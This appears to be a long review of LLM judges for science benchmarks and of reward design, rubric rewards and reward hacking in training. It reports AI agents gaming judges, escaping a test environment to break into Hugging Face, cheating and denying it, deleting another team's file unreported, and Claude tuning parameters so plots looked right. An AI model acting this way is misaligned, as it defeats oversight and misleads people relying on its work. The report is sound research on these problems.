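The two judges, Opus and GPT-5.6 Sol, were about equally strict with GPT-6 Astra, but Opus was more lenient than GPT-5.6 Sol with Opus's own runs. You et al. interpret this as Opus being lenient towards its own model family. GPT-5.6 Sol, which comes from a rival company, could instead have been too strict with Opus, and no physicist ruled on the nine disputed Opus runs. Those nine disputes and the five over GPT-6 Astra's runs are too few to measure a bias precisely. Opus passed more often than GPT-6 Astra under both judges.

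Researchers usually report such comparisons with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by luck:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The judges' opinions mattered in 67 of Opus's runs, and they agreed on 58, or 86.6%. GPT-5.6 Sol passed 37 of the 67 and Opus passed 44. Two judges who passed runs at random at these rates would both pass 37/67 × 44/67 = 36.3% of them and both fail 30/67 × 23/67 = 15.4%, so they would agree 51.6% of the time. Kappa is therefore (0.866 − 0.516)/(1 − 0.516) = 0.72, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

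The conflict of interest is plainer in *Into the Unknown*, where GPT-6 Astra was the judge and also had the best integrity record of the models tested. Lee and colleagues chose it for its consistency. When each judge graded the same 52 papers four times, GPT-6 Astra gave 86.5% of the papers the same overall grade every time, compared with 57.7% for Opus 5.5. They point out that a judge's grades can be consistent and still differ from those of experts.

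In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) had Opus 5.5 regrade 30 of the papers under the same rubric. It passed 12 of them on integrity, twice as many as GPT-6 Astra had. The two judges agreed on 81% of the individual integrity conditions, but kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.38. Most conditions are met, so the judges would agree about 70% of the time by chance. The table gives the average percentage of integrity conditions that each judge marked as failed.

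| Papers by agents from | GPT-6 Astra as judge | Opus 5.5 as judge |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 3.5% | 1.3% |
| Anthropic | 16.7% | 8.1% |
| Makers of open-weight models | 27.6% | 23.9% |

Opus was more lenient with all three groups of agents, and most lenient with Anthropic's. With 30 papers, the extra leniency towards Anthropic's agents could easily be chance. OpenAI's agents had the fewest failures even when Opus, an Anthropic model, was the judge, so favouritism is unlikely to explain their lead.

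A grader with no family gives the same result. Alfaqeeh and colleagues wrote a program that looks up each number in a paper among the agent's result files. It certifies the number only if the label beside it in the file resembles the wording in the paper, and if none of ten slightly different values would fit as well. For example, it certified an entropy of 0.8749 because a results file contained 0.87487 under the label "half_chain_entropy_bits". The program certified 76% of the numbers in GPT-6 Astra's papers, 63% in GPT-5.6 Sol's, and between 8% and 17% in those of the other seven agents. (It finished checking only four of GPT-6 Astra's papers, and it misses about two-thirds of the numbers that do have a proper source.)

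The judge rated Opus 5.5's integrity about as highly as GPT-5.6 Sol's, but the program certified only 14% of Opus's numbers. The rubric has only two or three conditions per paper about where numbers come from. Alfaqeeh and colleagues suspect that the judge checked only a few headline results, which Opus had reported correctly.

### How well do experts agree with each other?

The 64% agreement between judge and scientist is hard to interpret without knowing how often a second scientist would agree with the first. Lee and colleagues asked only each original paper's author, so their study doesn't measure this. Experts in other studies have disagreed a good deal. The physics students in the Yale-led audit disagreed in 29% of cases, and METR's maintainers also disagreed with earlier decisions to merge patches.

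Alfaqeeh and colleagues measured human agreement on the narrower question of whether a number in an agent's paper belongs to the result that the sentence describes. Two people labelled 48 numbers and agreed on 94% of them (kappa 0.89), partly because the first had changed four labels after a check against the written rules. With the original labels, kappa was 0.75. When the same person relabelled 20 numbers from an earlier batch without seeing the old labels, only 15 of the labels matched. The team was still working out its rules during that earlier batch, so clear rules may matter as much as expertise.

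Clear rules can also make people agree on the wrong answer. Two people could agree perfectly if the rule were that a number is supported whenever it appears anywhere in the agent's files. But of 53 unsupported numbers in the study, 47 did appear in the files, where they referred to something else, such as a different experiment or a standard deviation instead of a mean. In the two samples that Alfaqeeh and colleagues labelled, this rule would have accepted between 87% and 95% of the unsupported numbers.

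When a judge is scored by how often it agrees with an expert, the expert's mistakes also distort the score. If the expert is right about 90% of yes-or-no verdicts, a perfect judge would agree with the expert 90% of the time. A judge that is also right 90% of the time, but whose mistakes are independent of the expert's, would agree in 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of cases. A judge that makes exactly the expert's mistakes would agree 100% of the time, although it is only 90% accurate. Someone choosing the judge with the highest agreement would therefore choose this one over the perfect judge.

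### Which precautions help?

Radha, Meyerhofer and colleagues (2026) combined several of the usual precautions in *Assessing Language Models for Scientific Applications*. They wrote 250 questions about inertial confinement fusion, in which lasers or other drivers compress a capsule of fuel, and gave them to 22 models. A program scores empty, truncated or unreadable answers as zero, so the judges never see them. Three judge models from different companies then grade the rest without knowing which model wrote them. For a numerical question, the value counts for 55% of the mark, the method for 20%, the units for 15%, and the assumptions and uncertainty for 10%. The final mark is the median of the three judges' marks, and it can't exceed 40% if at least two judges find a critical physics error.

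Taking the median of several judges' scores limits the effect of one judge's mistake. In one case, a judge gave 100 to an answer with a critical error, while the other two gave it 40. The median was 40, but the average would have been 60. If three judges each get 10% of yes-or-no verdicts wrong, and their mistakes are unrelated, the majority is wrong only 2.8% of the time. If they all make the same mistakes, the majority is still wrong 10% of the time. Language models learn from much of the same text, so the real error rate is probably between these two figures. All three judges in the first example ranked the same three models highest, in the same order. Together with the regrading of FrontierPhysics and Into the Unknown, this suggests that changing the judge affects rankings less than pass rates.

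Two of the fusion judges, GPT-5.4 and Nemotron Ultra, were also contestants, so they graded their own answers, with the names hidden. They came third and fourth, so judging themselves didn't put either first. Radha and colleagues didn't repeat the grading with the names visible, so we don't know how much hiding them helped. Alfaqeeh and colleagues cite research in which language models recognised and preferred their own writing, which can happen even without names. Blinding is also difficult when the judge reads an agent's logs, because details in them may identify the model.

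**Yes-or-no criteria.** Pairs of fusion judges agreed on 82% to 88% of verdicts about critical errors, but on only 60% to 76% of rubric points. Some of that difference arises because judges agree by chance more often when they have only two options. Splitting a grade into many small decisions can also make the overall grade less consistent if a paper must pass them all. In Lee and colleagues' test of consistency, Opus 5.5 repeated its ratings of individual conditions more reliably than GPT-6 Astra did, yet its overall grades changed more often. One changed rating can reverse the verdict on a paper that meets every other condition, but not on a paper that fails another condition.

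**Access to code and logs.** No study here graded the same work with and without access to code and logs, but the case for giving a judge that access is strong. A judge that saw only the finished paper could hardly have detected most of the integrity failures in Into the Unknown. A judge can still misread the evidence, though. Alfaqeeh and colleagues showed Opus 5.5 the same file excerpts that their human labellers had seen, and it accepted 19 of the 47 numbers that belonged to something else.

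Radha and colleagues checked the three judges' grades on ten questions and agreed with all 30. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because even if the 30 grades were independent, a judge with a 10% error rate would make no mistakes about 4% of the time. The result is also hard to reconcile with the judges' disagreements. If the two judges who disagreed most gave the same grade to 60% of answers, they would agree on all ten questions less than 1% of the time. The researchers probably checked whether each grade was reasonable rather than exactly right. The FrontierPhysics audit is more informative because physicists examined 168 complete runs, but it took dozens of specialists.

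Combining two different kinds of grader may use experts' time better. When Alfaqeeh and colleagues accepted a number only if both their program and Opus 5.5 did, 51 of the 52 accepted numbers had a proper source. The program tends to miss numbers in crowded sentences, while Opus too readily accepts a plausible match. The pair still left 43 of the 94 properly sourced numbers unconfirmed, and a person would have to check those.

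## Can models be trained on tasks that have no exact checker?

A judge model that misgrades one answer in ten can still rank models sensibly in a benchmark. Its errors matter more in training, because the model being trained produces thousands of answers in every round and gets a reward each time the judge wrongly accepts one. Developers still use judges because many worthwhile questions have answers that no matching program can grade. They can ask a judge whether an answer agrees with the reference, reward reasoning that makes the reference answer more probable, or score responses against a rubric.

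### A judge that gives graded rewards

Even answers to exam questions are often too hard for a matching program to check. In *Crossing the Reward Bridge*, Su, Yu and colleagues (2025) estimate that rules can check the answers to only 60.3% of the mathematical questions they studied and 45.4% of the questions from a wide mix of subjects. Their training method replaces the rules with a judge.

1. The model attempts a question for which an expert has written a reference answer.
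2. The judge sees the question, the reference answer and the last line of the attempt, and must say whether the two answers match.
3. The reward is the probability that the judge gave to "match", which a program can read from the judge's output.
4. The training program converts the rewards into advantages, much as in RLVR.

Suppose four attempts get match probabilities of 0.95, 0.55, 0.45 and 0.05. A yes-or-no judge would most likely pass the first two and fail the others, which gives advantages of +1, +1, −1 and −1. The graded rewards give +1.41, +0.16, −0.16 and −1.41, so the two doubtful attempts hardly affect training.

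Running a large judge on every attempt takes a lot of computation. Su and colleagues collected 160,000 verdicts from Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, a model with 72 billion parameters, and trained a model a tenth of that size to reproduce them. They then used different rewards to train copies of another small model. The table shows the percentage of test questions each copy answered correctly, for one of the three training algorithms they tried.

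| Reward | School mathematics | College subjects |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 43.4 | 15.0 |
| Response contains the reference answer | 58.5 | 26.3 |
| Share of words in common with the reference | 44.6 | 16.6 |
| Small judge, yes or no | 63.0 | 28.1 |
| Small judge, graded | 62.9 | 30.0 |
| Large judge, graded | 62.4 | 30.6 |

The small judge worked about as well as the large one. Graded verdicts made no difference in mathematics, probably because the judge was nearly certain most of the time. In the college subjects, graded verdicts added about two points with one algorithm, four with a second and nothing with a third. Counting the words an answer shares with the reference also gives a graded reward, but it worked much worse than a plain rule, because a few extra words in a correct answer reduce the proportion that match.

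The gap between rules and judges widened with more training data. As the number of training questions grew from 20,000 to 100,000, accuracy on college subjects fell from 26.2% to 16.9% when the rule graded the training answers and rose from 30.8% to 35.0% when the small judge did. Su and colleagues don't establish why the rule did so badly. It rejects correct answers that are worded differently from the reference answer and accepts responses that list several possible answers, so the model may have learned from both kinds of error.

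One weakness of the test is that Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, which was used to train the small judge, also graded the final answers. If the trained model had learned to exploit a flaw that the two judges share, its score would have been inflated. The grades agreed closely with GPT-4o's (kappa above 0.86), which makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out, because the same trick can work on several language models.

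### Rewarding reasoning that makes the answer probable

A model can be trained without a judge. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, so a program can calculate how likely the model is to write a given answer after a given piece of reasoning. *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses this probability as the reward in a method called VeriFree.

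1. The model reasons about the question and stops just before giving its answer.
2. The program inserts the reference answer at that point.
3. It calculates the probability that the model would have written this answer itself.
4. It makes reasoning with an above-average probability more likely and other reasoning less likely. It also trains the model to write the reference answer, with more weight where the reasoning already led there.

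reward = P(reference answer, given the question and the reasoning)

For example, a model might have to find the value of c that gives the circle x² − 10x + y² + 6y + c = 0 a radius of 1. Completing the square gives 34 − c = 1, so c = 33. The model might write "33" with probability 0.95 after correct reasoning and 0.02 after a sign error. An ordinary checker would reward the correct reasoning with 1 in 95% of cases and 0 in the rest, for an average of 0.95. VeriFree uses the probability itself as the reward, so if only one string of text is correct, it gives the same average reward without the randomness of which answer the model writes.

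Zhou and colleagues trained models of three sizes on about 61,000 questions from many subjects and compared VeriFree with a small judge trained to compare answers. The table gives accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark, for the two larger models.

| Model and subject | Before training | With the judge | With VeriFree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, physics | 55.4 | 67.6 | 71.0 |
| 4B, computer science | 42.9 | 66.1 | 64.4 |
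| 4B, all subjects | 47.2 | 63.0 | 63.5 |
| 8B, physics | 62.1 | 71.6 | 73.1 |
| 8B, computer science | 61.2 | 63.9 | 71.5 |
| 8B, all subjects | 59.8 | 65.9 | 67.2 |

Both methods helped a lot, and the differences between them are mostly small. VeriFree uses less computing power because it needs no second model. A model also can't exploit it by responding with only "{", because nothing grades the model's own answer.

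The main limitation is answer length, because the probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If each token has a probability of 0.9, a six-token answer has a probability of 0.53 and a hundred-token answer about 0.00003. Zhou and colleagues kept only questions whose answers had fewer than seven tokens. *RLPR* (2025) avoids this limit by basing the reward on the individual token probabilities instead of their product.

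Tang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Verifiable Rewards*, use a logarithm instead, in a method called JEPO:

reward = log P(reference answer, given the question and the reasoning)

Suppose better reasoning raises the probability of a long proof from 10⁻³⁰ to 10⁻²⁸. Both probabilities are practically zero, but the natural logarithm rises from −69.1 to −64.5, which gives the model something to learn from.

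The logarithm also makes very bad attempts count too much. If one attempt gives the reference answer a probability of 0.8 and another gives it 0.01, the average probability is 0.405, but the average logarithm is −2.41, which corresponds to a probability of 0.09. A second version of JEPO therefore averages the probabilities over several attempts before taking the logarithm. Tang and colleagues found that this version generally worked better.

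The simpler version also trains the model to write the reference answer after every attempt, giving each attempt equal weight. Zhou and colleagues object that this can teach a model to ignore its own reasoning. If the reasoning concludes that 7 apples are left and the reference answer is 6, training pushes the model to write 6 anyway. JEPO's second version is less open to this objection because it weights each attempt by its share of the total probability. In the example with 0.8 and 0.01, the better attempt gets about 99% of the weight.

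According to Tang and colleagues, JEPO is as effective as RLVR on ordinary mathematics problems. On proofs, where RLVR can't be used without a grader, JEPO made the reference proofs more probable than supervised training did. This doesn't show that the model's own proofs were correct, because a model could learn the style of the reference proofs and still make mistakes in its own.

Both methods also favour one way of writing the answer. A model that reasons correctly but would write 1.6 gets little reward if the reference is 8/5. When Zhou and colleagues added equivalent forms of the answers to a mathematics training set, scores rose only slightly. A mismatch with the key would be more serious in the honeycomb problem, where a model using spin operators should get −2 but the key has −8, so training would discourage its correct reasoning.

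### Turning a rubric into a reward

Some questions ask for an explanation or advice, and a good response may share few words with any reference. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, give each question its own rubric. A language model writes the criteria from a reference answer and labels each one essential, important, optional or a pitfall to avoid. A judge then decides which criteria a response meets, and the reward is

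reward = total weight of the criteria met / total weight of all criteria

The weights are 1 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for avoiding a pitfall. RLVR is the special case in which the only criterion is that the answer is correct.

One of their questions is whether boric acid dissolves better in ethanol or in benzene. The two essential criteria in its rubric are giving the right answer (ethanol) and explaining it by the polarity of the two liquids. The rubric also has three important criteria, one optional one and one pitfall, for a total weight of 5.3. A short response that meets both essential criteria and avoids the pitfall scores 2.9/5.3 = 0.55. A long response that fails both essential criteria but meets all the others scores 3.3/5.3 = 0.62, so the wrong answer gets the higher reward. Fixed weights can cause this whenever there are many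 minor criteria, which is why benchmarks such as FrontierCode have blockers. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026), which trains models with checklists, likewise treats credit for incomplete responses as a source of error separate from the judge's mistakes.

The same question asks about "immulcifiers", apparently a misspelling of "emulsifiers". The rubric repeats the word and gives credit for explaining how immulcifiers work. When a language model writes a rubric from a flawed question, the question's errors can carry over into the reward.

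Gunjal and colleagues also tried giving the judge the whole rubric and asking for a single score from 1 to 10. This version did best overall. They reported relative gains of up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA-Diamond over a judge that gave a score from 1 to 10 without a rubric. HealthBench is a set of 5,000 medical conversations with rubrics written by doctors, and GPQA-Diamond is a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. A relative gain of 7% would take a score of 35% to about 37.5%.

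Another of their experiments, in which the training questions came from HealthBench itself, shows where the gains come from.

| What the judge sees besides the question and response | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 23.9% |
| A reference answer | 31.7% |
| A rubric written without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| A rubric written from a reference answer | 35.9% |
| A rubric written by people | 34.8% |

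Giving the judge a reference answer added 7.8 points, and turning that answer into a rubric added another 4.2. Rubrics written without a reference were hardly better than the reference alone. So all three families of methods work best, or only work, when somebody already has a good answer. They can use answers that no program could check, but for a research question that nobody has answered, only rubrics can be used, and an expert would have to write them.

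GPT-4o-mini was the judge during training and also graded HealthBench afterwards. The smaller gain on GPQA-Diamond is therefore stronger evidence, because a model can't improve its score on multiple-choice questions by writing in a way the judge rates highly.

### A comparison in physics

*Reward Design for Physical Reasoning in Vision-Language Models* (Lilienthal, Mukherjee and Horawalavithana, 2026) compares several rewards on the same physics problems. The researchers trained two small models that can read images on 2,000 illustrated problems and tested them on another 1,000. One model served as the judge that computed the rewards, and a model from a different company did the final grading. The table shows the percentage of correct test answers, averaged over three training runs.

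| Reward | Gemma 4 E2B | Molmo2-O 7B |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 4.7 | 5.7 |
| Required format | 7.1 | 4.5 |
| Format and correct answer | 18.3 | 8.5 |
| Format, correct answer and attention to the image | 17.1 | 9.7 |
| Rubric | 17.8 | 4.9 |

The rubric also rewards correct physics in the working:

reward = 0.50 × answer + 0.15 × principle + 0.15 × reasoning + 0.10 × unit + 0.08 × format

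Each part is scored from 0 to 1, with possible small penalties for length or missing reasoning. A wrong answer earns about 0.4 if the principle, unit and format are right and the reasoning is half valid.

This grading method, which resembles how a physics teacher would mark, worked no better than rewarding the answer, and on Molmo it worked worse. Molmo improved on the easier parts during training. Its score for naming the right principle rose from 0.80 to 0.90 and its score for units from 0.70 to 0.86, but its score for correct answers stayed near 0.06.

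The rubric can give a training signal even when every attempt at a problem is wrong. Only 28% of Molmo's groups of attempts contained both right and wrong answers, while 89% contained attempts with different rubric scores. But a model that picks the right unit isn't much more likely to have the right answer, so most of the extra signal didn't steer the model toward correct answers. The score for reasoning was more closely related to correctness, but including it didn't raise accuracy either.

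Both models were small and solved few problems. A stronger model would have more groups with both right and wrong attempts, so the rubric's other parts would probably matter less. Molmo's results with the rubric also varied a lot between runs.

### How much error can training tolerate?

In the earlier example, where two of eight attempts were correct, falsely rejecting one correct attempt gives that attempt an advantage of about −0.38, so training discourages correct reasoning. Whether this does lasting damage depends on whether the errors are random.

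Suppose the grader rejects each correct attempt at random half the time. There are three cases:

- With a probability of 1/4, it accepts both, and each gets +1.73.
- With a probability of 1/2, it accepts one, which gets +2.65, while the other gets −0.38.
- With a probability of 1/4, it rejects both, and the model learns nothing.

A correct attempt's average advantage is 1/4 × 1.73 + 1/2 × (2.65 − 0.38)/2 = 1.00. This is still positive, so the model improves, but more slowly than with a perfect grader, which would give an advantage of 1.73.

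Now suppose the grader always accepts angles in radians and always rejects them in degrees. If one correct attempt uses radians and another uses degrees, the one in degrees gets −0.38 every time. The model soon stops using degrees, which is harmless. But if the grader always rejects a valid method or sign convention, the model unlearns some correct physics in the same way.

Lilienthal and colleagues' experiments include a case of harmful random noise. Their attention reward measures how much of the model's attention falls on the parts of an image that aren't white. With this reward, Molmo averaged 11.5% across three physics benchmarks, and without it 10.7%. Adding random noise to the attention measurements cut the average to 6.6%, and more noise cut it to 4.8%. So a noisy extra reward was worse than no extra reward, even though the model still got a reward for correct answers. (The reward's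 benefit is itself puzzling, since rewarding attention to randomly chosen parts of the image worked about as well.)

Training can still work with a mediocre judge. When Gunjal and colleagues trained models with judges of different sizes, rubrics gave better results than single scores with every judge. The models scored 25.0% to 27.9% with rubrics and 22.0% to 25.4% without, and the improvement was largest with the smallest judge.

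A model's improvement after training does not prove that the reward was sound. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which models improved substantially even under spurious reward signals. Researchers who train a model with a new judge therefore need to compare any gain in its score with the gain from a spurious reward.

### When the score rises and quality doesn't

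To study the effects of long training against a judge, Mahmoud and colleagues trained the same small model with two different judges, on medical and on science questions. Every 25 rounds, a panel of three stronger models from different companies graded the responses with the same rubrics. The panel's scores did not affect training, so a widening gap between them and the training judge's scores would suggest reward hacking.

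They also counted how often all three panel members said a criterion wasn't met when the training judge had newly marked it as met since the previous check. The table shows these "false new credits" alongside the judges' errors before training. The error figures are shares of all verdicts, not the rates f and a.

| | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-oss-120B |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria wrongly credited: medicine | 10.3% | 4.8% |
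| Criteria wrongly denied: medicine | 6.8% | 3.2% |
| Criteria wrongly credited: science | 19.8% | 5.5% |
| Criteria wrongly denied: science | 4.4% | 2.4% |
| False new credits: medicine | 39%, rising to 65% | 15–21% |
| False new credits: science | 63%, rising to 75% | 19–28% |

Some false new credits would occur even without hacking, because a judge can score similar responses differently. The increase under GPT-4o-mini is therefore stronger evidence of hacking than the starting level. By the end, most of the model's new credits were undeserved. The judge's scores kept rising, but the panel's levelled off. Larger models, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, showed the same pattern in medicine.

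If responses initially met about 30% of the medical criteria, GPT-4o-mini's error rates as a judge were about f = 0.068/0.3 = 0.23 and a = 0.103/0.7 = 0.15, which makes the slope 1 − f − a about 0.62. If those errors were random, Rad and colleagues' result implies that the model trained with this judge should have kept improving. Instead, the trained model's score on HealthBench peaked at 29.3% after 200 rounds, and by round 450 it had lost a quarter of its gain. With the better judge, the score was still rising at the end of training, when it reached 31.6%.

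The two judges made similar kinds of mistakes, but GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many. They gave full credit when a response met only part of a criterion, treated implied points as stated, or accepted a related but different point. In the boric acid question, for instance, a response that mentions only that ethanol is polar might get credit for contrasting the two liquids.

A better judge can't fix a bad rubric. Mahmoud and colleagues had the three panel models compare medical responses from before and after training with GPT-oss-120B. The panel models preferred the trained model on 85.8% of the questions when they were given the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when they weren't. Training changed the ratings, on a scale from 1 to 7, as follows.

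| Quality | Change |
|---|---|
| Completeness | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | −0.85 |
| Relevance | −1.10 |
| Conciseness | −2.91 |
| Overall | −1.02 |

The likely reason is that about 90% of the rubrics' weight went to things a response should contain, and only about 9% to things like avoiding errors. It is easier to list the facts a good answer should mention than all the ways it could be wrong or misleading. The trained model wrote longer responses with more factual claims, including more false ones. Mahmoud and colleagues didn't test this explanation by changing the weights.

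The panel's preference can't replace human judgment, and each model had only one training run per setting. Still, these results make the gains in *Rubrics as Rewards* harder to interpret. Its training judge was GPT-4o-mini, and HealthBench also gives most of its weight to what a response should contain. A model could therefore score higher on HealthBench while its responses got worse in ways the benchmark hardly measures.

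### Defences against reward hacking

A stronger judge is the best-tested defence. In Mahmoud and colleagues' experiments, it cut the loss in overall quality from 2.26 to 0.95 points in medicine and from 1.65 to 0.31 in science. Some loss remained, and a stronger judge costs more to run because it must grade every response in every round.

Developers can also stop training before the damage is done. The training judge's score gives no warning, because it keeps rising, and a panel of strong models is expensive to consult. Mahmoud and colleagues found a cheaper signal in the model itself. They occasionally showed the model the rubric, let it write responses, and calculated how probable the same text would have been if it hadn't seen the rubric:

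gap = average log P(text without the rubric) − average log P(text with the rubric)

The averages are per token. The gap is normally negative and moves towards zero as the model learns to write, unprompted, what the rubric asks for. With GPT-4o-mini as judge, the gap stopped closing within 100 rounds of the point where the panel's scores peaked. But the gap can't detect a flaw in the rubric itself. With the stronger judge, it kept closing until the end of training, although the panel preferred the untrained model's responses when it didn't use the rubric.

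Penalising long responses is a more direct way to discourage padding. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), a report on a model of that name, describes a judge that compares each response with a fixed reference response and includes a length penalty in its score. The developers trained this judge with the help of another model, which reduced the judge's reward when it preferred the right response for a bad reason. In a 200-round test, this addition improved results by 0.5% to 3% on every benchmark.

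Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that rubrics could also include more criteria about what to avoid. In an early test, however, Gunjal and colleagues removed these criteria, called pitfalls, from their rubrics, and the HealthBench score stayed at 37.2%. They think language models are poor at anticipating the mistakes that matter, so pitfalls written by experts might work better.

### How often do current agents cheat?

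Agents that can run programs have more ways to cheat than models that only write answers. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) reports that in July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to look for the answers to a cybersecurity test. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026), published the same month, reports that all five leading models tested by the UK's AI Security Institute cheated on cybersecurity tasks, and that most wouldn't admit it when asked.

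In December 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan began publishing cheating rates for 20 models in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. Each rate is the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios based on ordinary tasks. Faisal (2026) explains in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that cheating includes tampering with the scoring program, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary that the agent should respect. One agent that had to free up space in storage shared by several teams deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and did not report it.

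| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The differences at the top of the table are less certain than they look, because a single scenario could account for the gap between OpenAI's and Anthropic's best models. An agent that cheats every time in one scenario and never in the other 24 has a cheating rate of 4%. The gap between those two models and Gemini 3.8 Flash is too large for one scenario to explain. Models from the same company can also differ widely, as the two Gemini models do.

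Outsiders can't tell from these rates how much of the cheating comes from faulty rewards in training, because the companies don't publish enough about how they train their models. There is some evidence for a connection. According to InternetUA, Anthropic research published in August found that models that learned to cheat during training went on to misbehave in more serious ways.

An agent that rarely cheats can still produce unreliable work. Opus 5.5 cheated in only 4.1% of Gray Swan's runs, but 11 of its 15 papers in Into the Unknown failed at least one integrity condition.

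## Does skill gained in mathematics carry over to physics and programming?

Skill in mathematics carries over only if a model that practises mathematics alone also improves at another subject, such as physics or programming. A grading method can carry over to a new subject without any transfer of skill. Su and colleagues, for example, used a judge model to train a small model on college subjects, and the small model improved by practising those subjects.

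Some skill gained in mathematics probably carries over to physics and programming. Training on mathematics rewards a model for splitting a problem into steps, trying simple cases and checking its work, and these habits help in most technical subjects. But it won't learn from mathematics problems which way an electron turns in a magnetic field, or what a particular Python function does.

### Training on mathematics, testing on other subjects

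Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, tested more than 20 openly available models whose developers had trained them to reason. The tests covered mathematics, other reasoning tasks such as science questions and programming, and everyday tasks such as following instructions. Most of the models that did well in mathematics had failed to carry their gains over to other areas. The study measures this with an index:

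index = 100 × average relative gain on other tasks / average relative gain in mathematics

Suppose training raises a model's mathematics score from 40% to 60%, a relative gain of 50%, and its programming score from 50% to 55%, a relative gain of 10%. The index is then 20, but it would be −20 if the programming score fell to 45%. The index is hard to interpret when the gain in mathematics is small. If the mathematics score had risen only from 40% to 42%, the same improvement in programming would give an index of 200.

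The 20 models differed in many ways besides their training subject, so Huan and colleagues also ran a controlled experiment in which they trained copies of one model, Qwen3-14B, only on mathematics. Some copies learned by supervised fine-tuning, which means reproducing worked solutions word for word, and others by reinforcement learning. Whether the training helped in other subjects depended partly on the method. The copies trained by reinforcement learning also improved in other subjects, while the fine-tuned ones often lost abilities.

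The likely reason is that fine-tuning changes the model more than reinforcement learning does. Fine-tuning trains the model to write text it would rarely have written itself, and the new habits show up in unrelated tasks. Reinforcement learning only makes some of the model's own attempts more likely. Huan and colleagues found large shifts in the outputs and internal workings of the fine-tuned copies, and much smaller ones after reinforcement learning.

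Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025) compared more subjects in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from a Cross-Domain Perspective*. They collected Guru, a set of 92,000 problems with checkable answers in mathematics, programming, science, logic, simulation and tables, and trained models on single subjects and on mixtures. The models readily improved at mathematics, programming and science when trained on other subjects, but to improve at logic puzzles, simulation and questions about tables, they had to train on those subjects directly.

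Simulation here includes predicting a program's output without running it. This task is close to programming, but the two responded differently to training. Cheng and colleagues attribute the pattern to the text used in the models' earlier training. The internet contains plenty of mathematics, code and science, so a little practice in one may bring out abilities the model already has in the others. It contains far fewer step-by-step traces of running programs.

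If this is right, much of the apparent transfer isn't newly learned skill. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards, and its score on a set of 500 mathematics problems rose by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo models didn't benefit in this way. Both transfer studies trained Qwen models, so they need a control that trains on mathematics with random rewards. If the science score also rose in that control, the model would hardly have learned the science from solving mathematics problems.

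It is also unclear how far these results apply to frontier models. A larger model's pretraining covers more of every subject, so on Cheng and colleagues' explanation, practice in mathematics should help it in more subjects. But companies train their models on many subjects and don't publish the mixture, so outsiders can't tell whether GPT-6 Astra's skill in physics comes from practice in mathematics or in physics itself.

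Wherever the skill comes from, the best models now have it, as Astra's near-perfect score on TheoPhysEval showed. Kagan-Kans reports that as recently as a colloquium in September, leading models were solving only about 60% of its problems. He also describes a Turkish physicist who had spent a year and 500 pages of hand calculation on the core of his doctoral thesis, which Claude Opus 5.5 reproduced in 10 hours. (The model may have read the published thesis.)

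### Less progress on open problems

By the end of November 2026, AI had solved the Navier–Stokes problem and helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis. It had done nothing comparable in theoretical physics. Chandra and colleagues wrote in October that agents working alone had not made a notable breakthrough there. On 4 December, a Chinese survey of the field, Huxiu's *数学刚被AI“攻陷”，物理学家会是下一批吗？* (2026), still found no major AI-led discovery.

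The most direct comparison comes from Ansari and colleagues, the Yale-led team that audited the physics benchmarks. They ran GPT-based agents of the kind that had succeeded on open mathematical conjectures on several open problems in theoretical physics. The agents made considerably less progress than on mathematics and didn't fully solve any of the problems. The comparison is useful because the same kind of system was tried in both fields. But the team describes the trial in only a few sentences of its conclusion, and doesn't name the problems or say how many there were or how much computing the agents used. The physics problems may simply have been harder than the mathematical ones.

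Chandra and colleagues suggest that agents are weak at choosing research problems. A physicist first needs a theory, then a good question about it, and then a way to turn that question into a calculation. Chandra and colleagues' own test starts after these three steps are done. They observe that agents asked to propose new problems dwell on details that a human would find uninteresting. When a problem turns out to be too hard, a good researcher switches to an easier one that is just as interesting, but agents are bad at this. Chandra and colleagues say that they can't quantify these impressions and that other researchers may have had different experiences.

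### What a supervisor had to catch

Matthew Schwartz, a physicist at Harvard, gives a more detailed account in *Vibe physics* (2026). In December 2025 he supervised Claude Opus 4.5 through a calculation that he might have given to a second-year graduate student. The calculation involved the C-parameter, a number that describes the shape of the spray of particles produced when electrons and positrons collide. The usual approximation breaks down at one value of C, and the project was to correct it there.

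Schwartz allowed himself only text prompts, so he couldn't edit files or paste in his own calculations. He first asked several models to write a paper in one run from a single prompt, and all of them failed. Claude then worked through a plan of 102 small tasks, and after three days it had a 20-page draft with equations and plots that looked right.

Much of it was wrong. Claude had been adjusting parameters to make the plots agree instead of looking for the errors. For one graph, Schwartz had asked for a band that combined three sources of uncertainty. Claude dropped one source as too large, then smoothed the curve to make it look better.

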